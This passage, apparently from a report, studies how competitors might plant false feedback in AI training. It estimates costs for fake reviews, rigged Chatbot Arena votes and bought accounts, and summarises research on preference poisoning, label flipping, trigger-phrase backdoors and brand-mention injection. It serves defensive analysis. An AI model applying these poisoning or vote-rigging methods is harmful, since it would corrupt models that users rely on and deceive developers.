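Whether rivals are close substitutes matters because an attack is profitable only if the victim's customers move to the attacker. Mayzlin and colleagues contrast neighbouring hotels with books on the same subject. A reader may buy two books about the same war, so damaging one doesn't necessarily help the other. Evidence from Threadless suggests that the number of competitors also matters. In a crowded market, most of the customers a victim loses will go to someone other than the attacker.

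There is more evidence on identity checks than the comparison of TripAdvisor and Expedia. Sterner describes research that used software to estimate the share of hotel reviews that were fake. Over time, that share stayed fairly stable on sites that required a booking and rose on sites that did not. In a laboratory game, people could alter the ratings others had given them, and they did so more often when it cost less. These findings are mostly about self-praise, but a lower cost should make attacks more attractive too.

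Applying the questions to AI gives a rough ranking. The last column is a judgement based on evidence from other markets, because nobody has measured these risks directly.

| Possible attacker | Close substitutes | Reputation at risk | Identity checks it would face | Likely to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI developer | Yes, from a few competitors | A great deal | Light for user ratings, stricter at contractors | Unlikely, unless it expects to stay hidden |
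| Small AI developer | Sometimes | Often little | The same | More likely, mainly against a similar firm |
| Contractor | Other contractors, rarely its clients | Most of its business | Almost none, since it handles the data | Very unlikely as company policy |
| Seller of an ordinary product | Often | Little for a small seller, more for a large brand | Light for user ratings | The most likely, for targeted changes |

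Large AI developers sell close substitutes, and there are few enough of them that each could expect a fair share of a damaged competitor's customers. In that respect they resemble the best designers at Threadless. But a large developer also resembles the owner of 41 hotels, because getting caught attacking a rival's coding assistant to help its own would damage its standing with all its customers, including businesses that trust it with confidential data. The employees who carried out the attack would also take personal risks, while most of the gain would go to the company.

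This restraint depends on whether the people who would punish the company matter to it. If Anthropic's accusations of covert copying are correct, Alibaba broke a competitor's rules despite its size. A company whose main customers live in another country may expect less anger from them, especially if the victim is a foreign competitor. Size is therefore weaker evidence of restraint across borders than within a single market.

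Small AI developers usually have less reputation to lose, and a founder who owns much of the company resembles the owner of a single hotel. But many have little reason to attack the leading models. Some build their products on those models and would suffer if the models got worse. Others compete with the leaders but could expect most customers who left one leader to go to another large company. A small developer has a better reason to attack a similar firm that collects few ratings, such as one selling the same kind of legal or medical assistant. Even then, the Yelp results suggest that a company with a weak reputation would first try to improve its own ratings, perhaps by adding votes for its model on a public comparison site.

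Contractors have the best access and the least reason to misuse it, since they could lose their customers as Scale AI did. They compete with each other, so a contractor might gain more by making another supplier's data look unreliable than by damaging a client's model. Part-ownership by a rival developer might give a contractor a reason to damage a client's model, but it could still lose its other clients if it were caught. Individual annotators are a greater concern than the company because, in many cases, one who took a bribe would lose at most a job.

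Sellers of ordinary products are the closest match, because they include the hotels and restaurants in these studies. Many are small, have one or two obvious competitors, and would suffer little national embarrassment if caught. But the 31 companies that Microsoft found planting instructions in assistants' memories were praising themselves rather than attacking rivals, as we would expect from most of the evidence on reviews.

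Sellers would probably try fake reviews and hidden instructions first, because false feedback takes effect so slowly. The sellers most likely to also give false feedback are those competing with a single close rival for customers who increasingly ask an AI assistant what to buy.

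## Pricing false reviews and votes

Sellers buy fake reviews in a large and fairly open market, so economists have been able to study what they pay. There is no known market for false feedback on AI models, but researchers have estimated what it would cost to manipulate votes on a public site that compares models, and others track the price of fake accounts. These figures allow a rough estimate of what a rival would pay for 1,000 false judgements.

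### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

Amazon marks a review as a verified purchase if the reviewer bought the product there. Expedia's booking rule makes fake hotel reviews expensive, but sellers on Amazon can recover most of the purchase price. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes the trade. A seller posts a picture of the product in a private Facebook group and asks for reviewers. A group member buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and gets the full price back from the seller through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. The refund depends on the five-star rating, and many reviewers never use or even open the product.

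Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers posted about 568 requests a day in each group, or roughly 13,000 a day across all groups, although this counts some sellers more than once because they posted in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

Over nine months, research assistants picked posts roughly at random and identified about 1,500 products. The typical product had been on sale for five months and already had 45 reviews and a 4.5-star rating, though earlier fake reviews may have contributed to both. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which fits the evidence from hotels and restaurants.

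### What one review costs a seller

In an example from the study, a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The reviewer pays Amazon $25 plus about $1.64 in sales tax. Amazon keeps a commission of 8 per cent and passes $23 to the seller, who sends the reviewer $27.37 to cover the price, the tax and PayPal's fee. The seller has lost $4.37 in cash and a product that cost $15, so the review costs $19.37. An ordinary sale of the same product earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review if it leads to about 2.4 extra sales.

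More generally, let λ be the seller's margin before Amazon's commission, as a fraction of the price. Both the cost of a review and the profit on a sale are proportional to the price, so the price cancels out:

$$\text{extra sales needed} = \frac{1.175 - \lambda}{\lambda - 0.08}$$

The 0.08 is Amazon's commission, and 1.175 is the full price plus that commission, tax and the PayPal fee. Amazon charges 15 per cent in many categories, which would raise the 2.4 extra sales to 3.4. The next table applies the formula to three $25 products, the first two of which come from the study.

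| Cost of making the product | Cost of one fake review | Profit on an ordinary sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.37 | $3 | 8.1 |
| $15 | $19.37 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $9 | $13.37 | $14 | 1.0 |

Fake reviews are more profitable for sellers whose products are cheap to make, because the product given away for each review costs them less and each sale earns them more. He et al. think many of the imported goods in their sample have margins like the one in the last row. If so, the market favours products that are poor value for customers.

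### What the reviews do for sales

A product's average weekly rating quickly rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, began to fall after about two weeks and was nearly back to 4.3 after a month. The number of new reviews each week roughly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but the paid reviewers bought some of the extra units.

Many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so this rise in sales doesn't show how much the reviews helped. Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 of the products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, but saw little or no increase in the number of reviews on display. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 whose sellers had recruited at other times.

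Amazon publishes a sales ranking rather than sales figures, and a lower number means more sales. The ranking number of the unlucky products rose by about 22 per cent, so they were selling less. For the others it fell by about 16 per cent, which He and colleagues give as the overall effect of fake reviews. The benefit was probably larger, because sellers tended to buy reviews when sales were already falling, and the decline would probably have continued, as it did for the unlucky products.

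With only 74 products in the comparison group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Those products were also older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched them with similar ones. The pandemic was changing what Americans bought in March 2020, but the method removes any change that affected all the products equally. When the researchers moved the assumed deletion date four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely.

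It is harder to say whether a particular seller made money. Ten reviews of the product that costs $15 to make would cost about $194, which would take 24 extra sales to recover. At four extra sales a week, the average rise in the study, that would take six weeks even if none of those sales went to paid reviewers. Sales fell again once recruitment stopped, so this seller might well lose money. The seller of the $9 product would need about ten extra sales and could recover the cost in less than three weeks. He et al. conclude that buying reviews is profitable, but that seems safe to say only for goods with high margins.

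Their calculation leaves out punishment, but Amazon did little to punish these sellers. It eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the reviews of these products, but a typical deleted review had been up for 53 days, and a typical recruitment campaign lasted only six days. The researchers did not see Amazon remove many products or ban sellers, and the products kept their better positions in search results for at least two months after recruitment ended.

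Customers did more to correct the ratings. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. One-star reviews became more common, especially for very new products, and many came from customers who said the product had broken or was a waste of money. To maintain a high rating this way, a seller has to keep paying for reviews.

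Buying a fake negative review of a competitor's product costs more than buying a fake positive review of one's own. If the competitor's product also sells for $25, the attacker has to refund the reviewer $27.37 and gets nothing back from Amazon. That is 41 per cent more than the $19.37 a seller pays for a fake positive review. The competitor also makes a sale, and any customers it loses may go to sellers other than the attacker. For these reasons, He and colleagues doubt that fake negative reviews are common on Amazon.

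This protection doesn't extend to AI developers that collect ratings from users of a free service. The attacker buys nothing, and the developer pays for the computing behind each answer. Price may be one reason Amazon sellers rarely attack each other, but it would not stop a company from rating a rival's chatbot.

### How many votes it takes to move a model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) estimates the cost of casting false votes on AI answers. Huang and colleagues worked with the operators of the comparison site Chatbot Arena and simulated an attack using about 1.7 million of its past votes. The simulation did not affect the real ranking, and the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate it.

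The site picks two models at random for each question, so an attacker who wants to raise or lower a particular model's ranking has to wait for that model to come up. The simulated attacker recognised its target 95 per cent of the time and voted only when it thought the target was there. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and the attacker had to ask about 45,000 questions to cast them, or about 65 for each vote.

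Pushing a competitor down took similar effort. The last column of the table shows what share of the votes involving the target model were false.

| Change in the target's position | False votes | Questions asked | False-feedback share for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 | 3.4% |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 | 3.7% |
| First to fifth | 1,315 | 82,000 | 8.3% |
| Third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 | 3.9% |

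The third-placed model's rank was harder to change because the model already had more than 77,000 votes, about five times as many as the leader. An attacker could change a newly released model's rank with fewer votes and fewer questions, because the model has few votes and the site shows it more often. Its developer is also likely to care most about the ranking just after release.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) reports a second simulation, which also used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's position. The two studies roughly agree on how many votes it takes to change a ranking, but the number of false judgements needed to change a trained model could be quite different.

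Huang and colleagues add that a developer can promote its own model far more easily than it can attack someone else's, because it knows its own model better and can recognise its answers more reliably. In the review market, too, praising one's own product is simpler than attacking a rival's.

People outside the AI industry now have a reason to buy votes, although there is no evidence that anyone has done so. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on the site's text ranking on 31 December 2026, according to DeFi Rate, a website that covers prediction markets. Someone with a large bet would need the ranking to change only for the moment when the exchange checks it.

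### How defences change the cost of voting

Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's bill into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{preparation} + (\text{accounts} \times \text{price per account}) + (\text{actions} \times \text{price per action})$$

Preparing the attack is a one-off cost, estimated at no more than $440. On a site with no defences, one account can carry out the whole attack and each question or vote costs almost nothing, so the total is about $440. Chatbot Arena has always had some protection against automated voting.

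Each defence raises a different cost for the attacker. Requiring a login tied to an email address or phone number makes each account more expensive. Limiting how much one account can do means the attacker needs more accounts. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, add a cost per action, because attackers can pay services to solve them. At one cent per puzzle, an attacker who asked 45,000 questions would pay an extra $450.

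The site can also ignore or give less weight to questions that people have asked before. The attacker then has to repeat the preparation for every new question, at about $2.20 each. Huang and colleagues do not give a total for a defended site, but at that price 45,000 questions would cost $99,000. This defence raises the cost of an attack by far the most, because the attack needs so many questions. It may not work against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can sometimes recognise the model's answers without this preparation.

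Even $99,000 is not much for a large AI company. Huang and colleagues accept that a site can hardly stop a rich attacker who hires many people to vote, because those votes would look legitimate. Defences can make an attack more expensive, but some competitors could still afford it.

### What accounts and people cost

The price of a fake account depends largely on the phone number behind it. Many online services text a code to each new user, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

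| Where the phone number comes from | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, and buyers there must show photo identification. These barriers make little difference if an attacker can register an account in one country and use it in another, as people often do on Facebook.

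The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index covers OpenAI and hundreds of other services, and its *Methodology* puts the typical price of verifying an account by phone at around 50 cents. At that price, an attacker on Chatbot Arena who could ask 100 questions per account would need 450 accounts, costing $225. A login requirement therefore adds little to the cost of an attack unless the site also sets a very low limit on questions per account or asks for something harder to get than a phone number.

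When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and more than 90 per cent of the time with another. At the lower rate, a verification priced at 50 cents costs about $2.40 per success. The more reliable vendors tend to use physical SIM cards, which platforms find harder to tell from those of ordinary customers. A phone number only gets the attacker through registration, and a suspicious developer can still ask for proof of identity, as Anthropic sometimes does.

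Social media vendors also sell likes and comments directly. According to the index's methodology, €10 buys 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up takes about as much effort as liking a post, so these votes could become as cheap as likes if vendors started selling them. For now, a competitor would probably have to find its own recruits or write its own software to cast false votes.

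### The cost of 1,000 false judgements

The estimates for the four channels into AI training assume that an ordinary recruit costs $15 an hour and spends two minutes on each rating, and that an annotator earns between $20 and $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each comparison. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. The first two rows show Amazon reviews for comparison.

| Type of false judgement | Cost of 1,000 | Main assumptions |
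|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews praising the seller's own product | $19,400 | A $25 product that costs $15 to make |
| Amazon reviews attacking a competitor's product | $27,400 | A $25 product |
| Ratings inside a chatbot | $550 | Ten ratings per account, at 50 cents an account |
| Comparisons by a contractor's annotators | $2,000 to $10,000 | A bribe equal to the annotator's normal pay |
| Votes about one model on a public comparison site | $440 with no defences, about $140,000 if every question must be new | 65 questions for each vote |
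| Records in a published dataset | About $5 | AI writes two answers to each of 1,000 questions |

False ratings inside a chatbot are cheap. Of the $550 total, $500 goes to paying people. An attacker who used each account only once would also spend $500 on accounts, for a total of $1,000. Even then, a false rating would cost about a twentieth as much as a fake Amazon review.

The contractor pays its annotators' wages, so a rival would pay only the bribe. Annotators who care little about the job might accept less than their normal pay, but a doctor who could lose well-paid work might want far more. Each person the rival approaches could also report the offer, and the table doesn't include that risk.

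The low price of dataset records is misleading because it covers only the text, at the $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Huang and colleagues used for the most expensive models in their study. A rival still can't make the target developer train on the records.

These estimates exclude the cost of planning, management and secrecy, and they count judgements submitted rather than judgements used. If a developer discarded nine-tenths of the false ratings, each one that remained would cost $5.50 instead of 55 cents, and getting 10,000 into the training data would cost $55,000. That is still a small sum for most AI companies, so the price is unlikely to deter a serious competitor. Uncertainty about whether the attack would work and the risk of getting caught probably matter more.

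### How AI agents change the price

AI agents can operate a web browser, ask questions and write text, so an attacker needs fewer people. Suppose an agent uses 10,000 tokens to produce one rating. At $5 per million tokens, that costs five cents, compared with 50 cents for a human recruit. The labour cost of 1,000 ratings falls from $500 to $50. Including $50 for accounts, the total falls from $550 to $100.

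The University of Cambridge describes a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations, and its researchers say such networks are becoming more persuasive and harder to spot. Rating a chatbot is in some ways easier than holding a conversation, since the account never has to convince another person that it is human.

Agents lower the cost of false feedback most where it used to require writing or expertise. A comment on social media cost 50 times as much as a like, presumably in part because someone had to write it. An agent can now add a plausible explanation to a rating for a fraction of a cent, so a detailed comment is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it. An agent can also ask realistic questions about tax law or heart disease, which a recruit paid $15 an hour probably could not do. This makes false feedback cheaper on specialised subjects,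 which attract few honest ratings.

The defence based on new questions also weakens as AI gets cheaper. Most of the $2.20 per question pays for text from other models. If the price of that text fell by 90%, 1,000 votes about one model would cost about $14,000 rather than $140,000.

Phone numbers still depend on SIM cards, which agents do not make cheaper. A developer that required a more expensive form of identification would therefore keep much of its protection, though it might lose some honest users unwilling to provide it. Agents also barely reduce the price of a fake Amazon review, because most of the cost is the product itself. They would not make annotators much cheaper to bribe either, because the bribe mainly compensates annotators for the risk of losing their jobs.

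## Measuring how much false feedback changes a model

A rival that buys false judgements is trying to change someone else's model. In experiments, changing a model's general behaviour has required between 5 and 20 per cent of its feedback to be false. Changing what a model said about one obscure subject took a few hundred false ratings, but the models were small and nobody filtered the data.

### Random mistakes in the records

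Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but a software fault records one choice in ten the wrong way round. Of every 100 people, 80 choose A, and the fault leaves 72 of those choices intact. It also turns 2 of the 20 choices for B into choices for A, so A's recorded share is 74 per cent. The same reasoning works for any honest share p and any fraction e of reversed labels:

$$\text{recorded share} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

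The last column of the table gives the difference between the two answers' scores under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Labels reversed | Recorded share for A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Answer A stays ahead until the fault reverses half of the labels. Even below that level, the developer needs more comparisons to tell two closely matched answers apart, about 1.6 times as many with 10 per cent of labels wrong and about six times as many with 30 per cent wrong.

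Recruits who always pick B do more damage than random mistakes, because mistakes also turn some choices for B into choices for A. In the earlier 55 to 45 example, recruits needed a 9 per cent share to bring the answers level, whereas randomly reversing 9 per cent of the labels would leave A ahead with 54 per cent.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) both distinguish ordinary annotation errors from reversals that an attacker chooses for their effect on the model. A developer whose annotators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time can't assume that deliberately false feedback at the same rate would do no more harm.

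### Making a rival's model worse in general

The scenario that Wei and Zhang study, in which a developer retrains its model each round on outputs that users and a competitor's recruits pick, follows a mathematical rule. Let w(x) be the weight that honest users give to output x, so that they pick an output with weight 3 three times as often as one with weight 1. Let v(x) be the weight that the recruits give it, and let f be the false-feedback share. If users have a very large number of outputs to choose from, the proportion of x changes as follows:

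$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-f)\,\frac{w(x)}{\bar{w}} + f\,\frac{v(x)}{\bar{v}}\right]$$

Here w̄ and v̄ are the average weights over everything the current model produces. With no recruits, an output becomes more common if honest users like it more than the average output. Recruits can slow or reverse this by favouring other outputs.

Averaging the honest weights over the next round's outputs shows whether the model is getting better for its real users:

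$$\bar{w}_{t+1} = \bar{w}_t + (1-f)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}_t} + f\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar{v}_t}$$

The variance term is never negative, so honest choices help whenever some outputs are better than others. The covariance term measures whether the recruits tend to pick what honest users like. It is zero for people who click at random and negative for people who pick what honest users dislike. A large enough negative value cancels the honest users' contribution. For cases where users choose from a limited number of outputs, Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds that use the same variance and covariance.

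An illustration worked out from their rule, with invented numbers, shows how many recruits this might take. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of good and bad answers. Honest users give good answers a weight of 3 and bad ones a weight of 1, and the recruits do the reverse. If p is the proportion of good answers, the rule becomes:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p\left[\frac{3(1-f)}{1+2p} + \frac{f}{3-2p}\right]$$

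The proportion of good answers, p, stops rising when it reaches 1 or 1.5 − 2f, whichever is lower, where f is the share of feedback that is false. These two limits are equal when f is 25 per cent, so the model still converges on good answers when f is below that, but p stalls short of 1 when f is above it.

| False-feedback share | Good answers after 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
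| 0% | 75% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A quarter of the users can hold back the other three-quarters because honest users have less influence as the model improves. Once nearly every answer is good, they have few bad ones to reject, while each recruit can still look for the rare bad answer and pick it. Even when recruits make up 40 per cent of users, the model ends up better than it began, though the competitor has limited its rival's progress. If the same 40 per cent clicked at random, the model would still converge on good answers.

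The threshold depends on how strongly people prefer good answers. With weights of 9 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, it falls to 10 per cent, because the recruits are then nine times as likely to pick a bad answer as a good one. But the damage is small just above that threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, good answers would still settle at about 88 per cent.

Wei and Zhang's own experiments used small image models and simulated users. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The simulated users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first and trucks last. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 pictures and then trained on 25,000 that a reward model selected.

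With honest comparisons, the model gradually came to produce mostly aeroplanes. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the comparisons at random, it still produced a fair number of aeroplanes and cars, though the results varied a lot between runs. When they chose which 20 per cent to reverse, the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. After a single round, the average picture scored 6.4 out of 10 with honest comparisons and about 5.5 with the chosen reversals.

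The quality of the pictures did not noticeably decline, so customers would have received clear pictures of the wrong things. In a second experiment, with 100 classes, the model also produced steadily fewer of the pictures users wanted.

A share of 20 per cent did more damage here than in the worked example, perhaps because the reward model applied what it had learned from the reversed comparisons to pictures that nobody had compared. The attacker also had considerable advantages, because it knew what users liked, could choose the most damaging comparisons and knew how many of its reversals would count. A real competitor would have to guess how much of its false feedback the developer had used.

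Wei and Zhang tested mixing in real data, meaning material that the model did not generate, as a defence. They tried one part real data to four parts corrupted data, equal parts, and four to one. The real data pulled the model back towards the original mix of pictures, but not towards what users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

Real data limits how far feedback can move a model in either direction, so it also removes much of the benefit of honest feedback. In the worked example, suppose half of the training data in every round comes from the original even mix of good and bad answers. If users are honest, good answers settle at 68 per cent. If 40 per cent of the feedback is false, they settle at about 54 per cent, below the 70 per cent the model would have reached without the real data.

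Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied how an annotator could make a language model's answers longer by reversing choices between answers, without being able to write or edit them. Reversing 5 per cent of the choices in a dataset of about 160,000 made three models' answers 55 to 163 per cent longer. In a dataset half that size, the increase was 25 to 44 per cent. The researchers then found ways to keep much of the effect on the larger dataset with 20 to 30 per cent fewer reversals.

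The result shows that reversed choices alone can change a model's manner on every subject, although longer answers are not necessarily worse. Reversing 5 per cent of the larger dataset means reversing about 8,000 choices, which would take one annotator 800 hours at six minutes each. Kusaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see everyone else's choices, which an ordinary annotator usually can't.

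Their theory suggests that a more detailed reward model is harder to steer, as long as training doesn't change the features it uses to describe answers. In practice it often does, and the theory then gives developers much less reassurance.

### Changing what a model says about one subject

A targeted change can take far fewer judgements. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false by asking it questions and rating its answers. The test used a public model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have many times more.

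The false claim concerned an imaginary animal. The researchers mixed 200 false ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model with KTO, the method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Before training, the model chose the false description of the animal in 5 per cent of two-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the questions used to collect the false ratings. Its score on a short test of general ability barely changed, so a developer that checked only such scores would not have noticed the effect of the false ratings.

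The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* includes tests in which the model had to write its own answer, and these tests make the result look much weaker.

| What the researchers tested | False ratings | All ratings | Answers with the false or unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal, two-choice questions | 200 | 2,000 | 51–65% |
| The same, trained with DPO | 200 | 2,000 | 11% |
| False claims, open questions | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% |
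| False financial news, two-choice questions | 200 | 2,000 | 81% |
| The same, with more honest ratings | 100 | 10,100 | 73% |
| Insecure computer code, open tasks | 200 | 2,000 | 60% |

When people asked an open question about the animal, the model usually answered from its earlier training, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were false. The share of answers containing false claims reached 16 per cent only in a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings among 10,000. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the results for open questions are the better guide to what customers would have seen.

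The untrained model already accepted the false news 34 per cent of the time, because small models tend to guess when they lack the relevant information, but the rise to 81 per cent after training is still large.

The insecure code is more worrying, since it appeared in 60 per cent of open programming tasks after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it something new. The model had seen both safe and unsafe code, so the ratings only had to make it prefer the unsafe kind. It may be similarly easy for a seller to make a chatbot recommend one familiar brand over another, though the researchers did not test this.

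The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false description in only about 11 per cent of two-choice questions and gave it in 5 per cent of open ones, compared with 51 and 65 per cent under KTO. Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable, which is hard to accept given these figures. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect some resistance, as its analysis suggests that DPO keeps a model closer to its starting point than RLHF does when an attacker wants a large change.

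*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, 10 per cent of the pairs used in DPO were false and designed to make a model express an unrequested negative opinion of a particular subject. Of the two models, one did so in 30 per cent of tests and the other in only 7 per cent. Yet both had learned the false preference almost perfectly. They assigned the higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer in fewer than 7 per cent of the false pairs before training and in about 99 per cent afterwards.

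A model can thus learn that one answer is better than another and still rarely write it, because both may be far less likely than some third answer. That would also explain why the model chose the imaginary animal so often in two-choice questions but mentioned it so rarely in open ones. Experiments that only ask a model to choose between two answers probably exaggerate the effect false feedback would have on a chatbot.

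The effect also depends on how much access the attacker has. In another test, Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training records instead of getting the model to produce them. With the same 10 per cent share, the model then chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of two-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. A contractor or dataset publisher could do this, but someone who can only press a thumbs-up button could not.

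### Praise and criticism of brands

An earlier study, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), was closer to commercial rivalry. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make models mention companies such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, either favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 false pairs to one dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to another of 349,000.

In the smaller dataset, the share of cases in which the reward model preferred an answer with a favourable mention to the answer people had chosen rose from 31 to 95 per cent. For unfavourable mentions, it rose from 14 to 80 per cent. Praise was somewhat easier to produce than criticism, as it is in the review market. The difference was much smaller in the larger dataset, where both figures reached around 90 per cent.

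The reward model predicted ordinary human choices as accurately as before, at about 72 per cent. In most of the experiments, one round of training against it doubled how often the main model mentioned the company in the intended way. Further rounds usually increased the effect.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 public models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the false feedback taught a model to mention a brand or a political topic whenever a question contained a certain phrase. When 3 per cent of the feedback was false, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 points in another. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost exactly as they would have after honest training.

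They also varied the share between 0.01 and 5 per cent and found that mentions grew exponentially with it. For mentions of Tesla by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, their fitted relation is

$$\ln m = 143f - 7.41$$

where m is the proportion of answers that mention Tesla. Each extra percentage point of false feedback multiplies the mentions by about 4.2.

| False-feedback share | Answers that mention Tesla, by the formula |
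|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude from this relation that even a minimal amount of false data can change a model substantially. That seems not to hold for this brand and model, because their formula predicts a mention in only one answer out of 400 when 1 per cent of the data is false. Mentions rise steeply only at higher shares, and the rise can't continue much beyond 5 per cent, because mentions can't exceed 100 per cent of answers. The formula fit well in most of the six cases they examined but less well in one.

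The size of the effect also depended on details other than the share. When the researchers changed only the phrase that triggered the mentions, the increase in the same Llama model ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points. An attacker who could not test its plan on the target model would have little idea how large an effect to expect.

In a second set of tests, a 5 per cent share of false feedback made answers less helpful whenever the phrase appeared. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by no more than 12. A competitor might therefore find it easier to make a model unhelpful than dishonest.

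Fu and colleagues also tried a version of DPO designed to tolerate random label errors, but it reduced the average damage only from 30 points to 29. Another method, designed to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced it to 23.

### Why the share on one subject matters most

In the experiment with the imaginary animal, 10 per cent of all the feedback was false, but all of the feedback about the animal was false, because no honest user had rated an answer about it. Similarly, the phrase in Fu and colleagues' tests appeared almost only in false records. If an attacker chooses a subject that nobody else rates, there are no honest ratings to counter the false ones, however much feedback the developer collects on other subjects.

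Suppose a developer has a million ratings, of which 300 concern answers about one brand of vacuum cleaner, and 180 of those 300 support recommending it. A competitor adds 200 false ratings against the brand, which would cost about $110 at the earlier estimate of $550 per 1,000. The false ratings are 0.02 per cent of all ratings but 40 per cent of those about the brand, and support for recommending it falls from 60 to 36 per cent. If the developer then collects another million ratings about cooking and tax, the false ratings' share of the total halves, but support for the brand stays at 36 per cent.

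Hillel and colleagues found in the news experiment that 100 false ratings still had a large effect when mixed with 10,000 honest ones. They suggest this happened because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, and honest ratings about other subjects don't counteract them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern at an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to continue ordinary text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce nonsense after a particular phrase. About 250 false documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. With only 100 false documents, the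 attack failed.

They got similar results when they trained models on example answers, a step that usually comes just before preference tuning. They did not test preference ratings, so their figure of 250 does not show how many false ratings an attacker would need.

Some theoretical work seems to conflict with this. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, the number of false judgements an attacker needs depends on how much preference data the developer already has. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* takes this to mean that the attacker may need many. The results probably differ because the theory concerns an attacker who wants to control everything the model does, and so must overcome honest feedback on every subject.

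If a developer collects 10 million ratings, making 5 per cent of them false would take half a million ratings, while changing the model on one neglected subject might take hundreds. Using false user ratings to degrade a model generally therefore looks impractical against the largest services, though a small company with a few thousand ratings would be much more exposed.

None of these experiments measured the effect of false ratings when honest users have also submitted many ratings on the same subject. The honest ratings would presumably reduce that effect, as in the vacuum cleaner example, so a false rating about a famous phone should matter less than one about a little-known accounting program. A reward model also generalises, so honest ratings of similar products might partly protect a product that has few of its own, but nobody has measured how much.

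### What small models and unfiltered data leave unproved

Larger models have not been reliably safer in the tests so far. In Fu and colleagues' tests of brands and political topics, the average effect in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 8 percentage points in the smallest model to 78 at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the effect fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. These patterns are too inconsistent to extend the results to the much larger models that leading companies sell.

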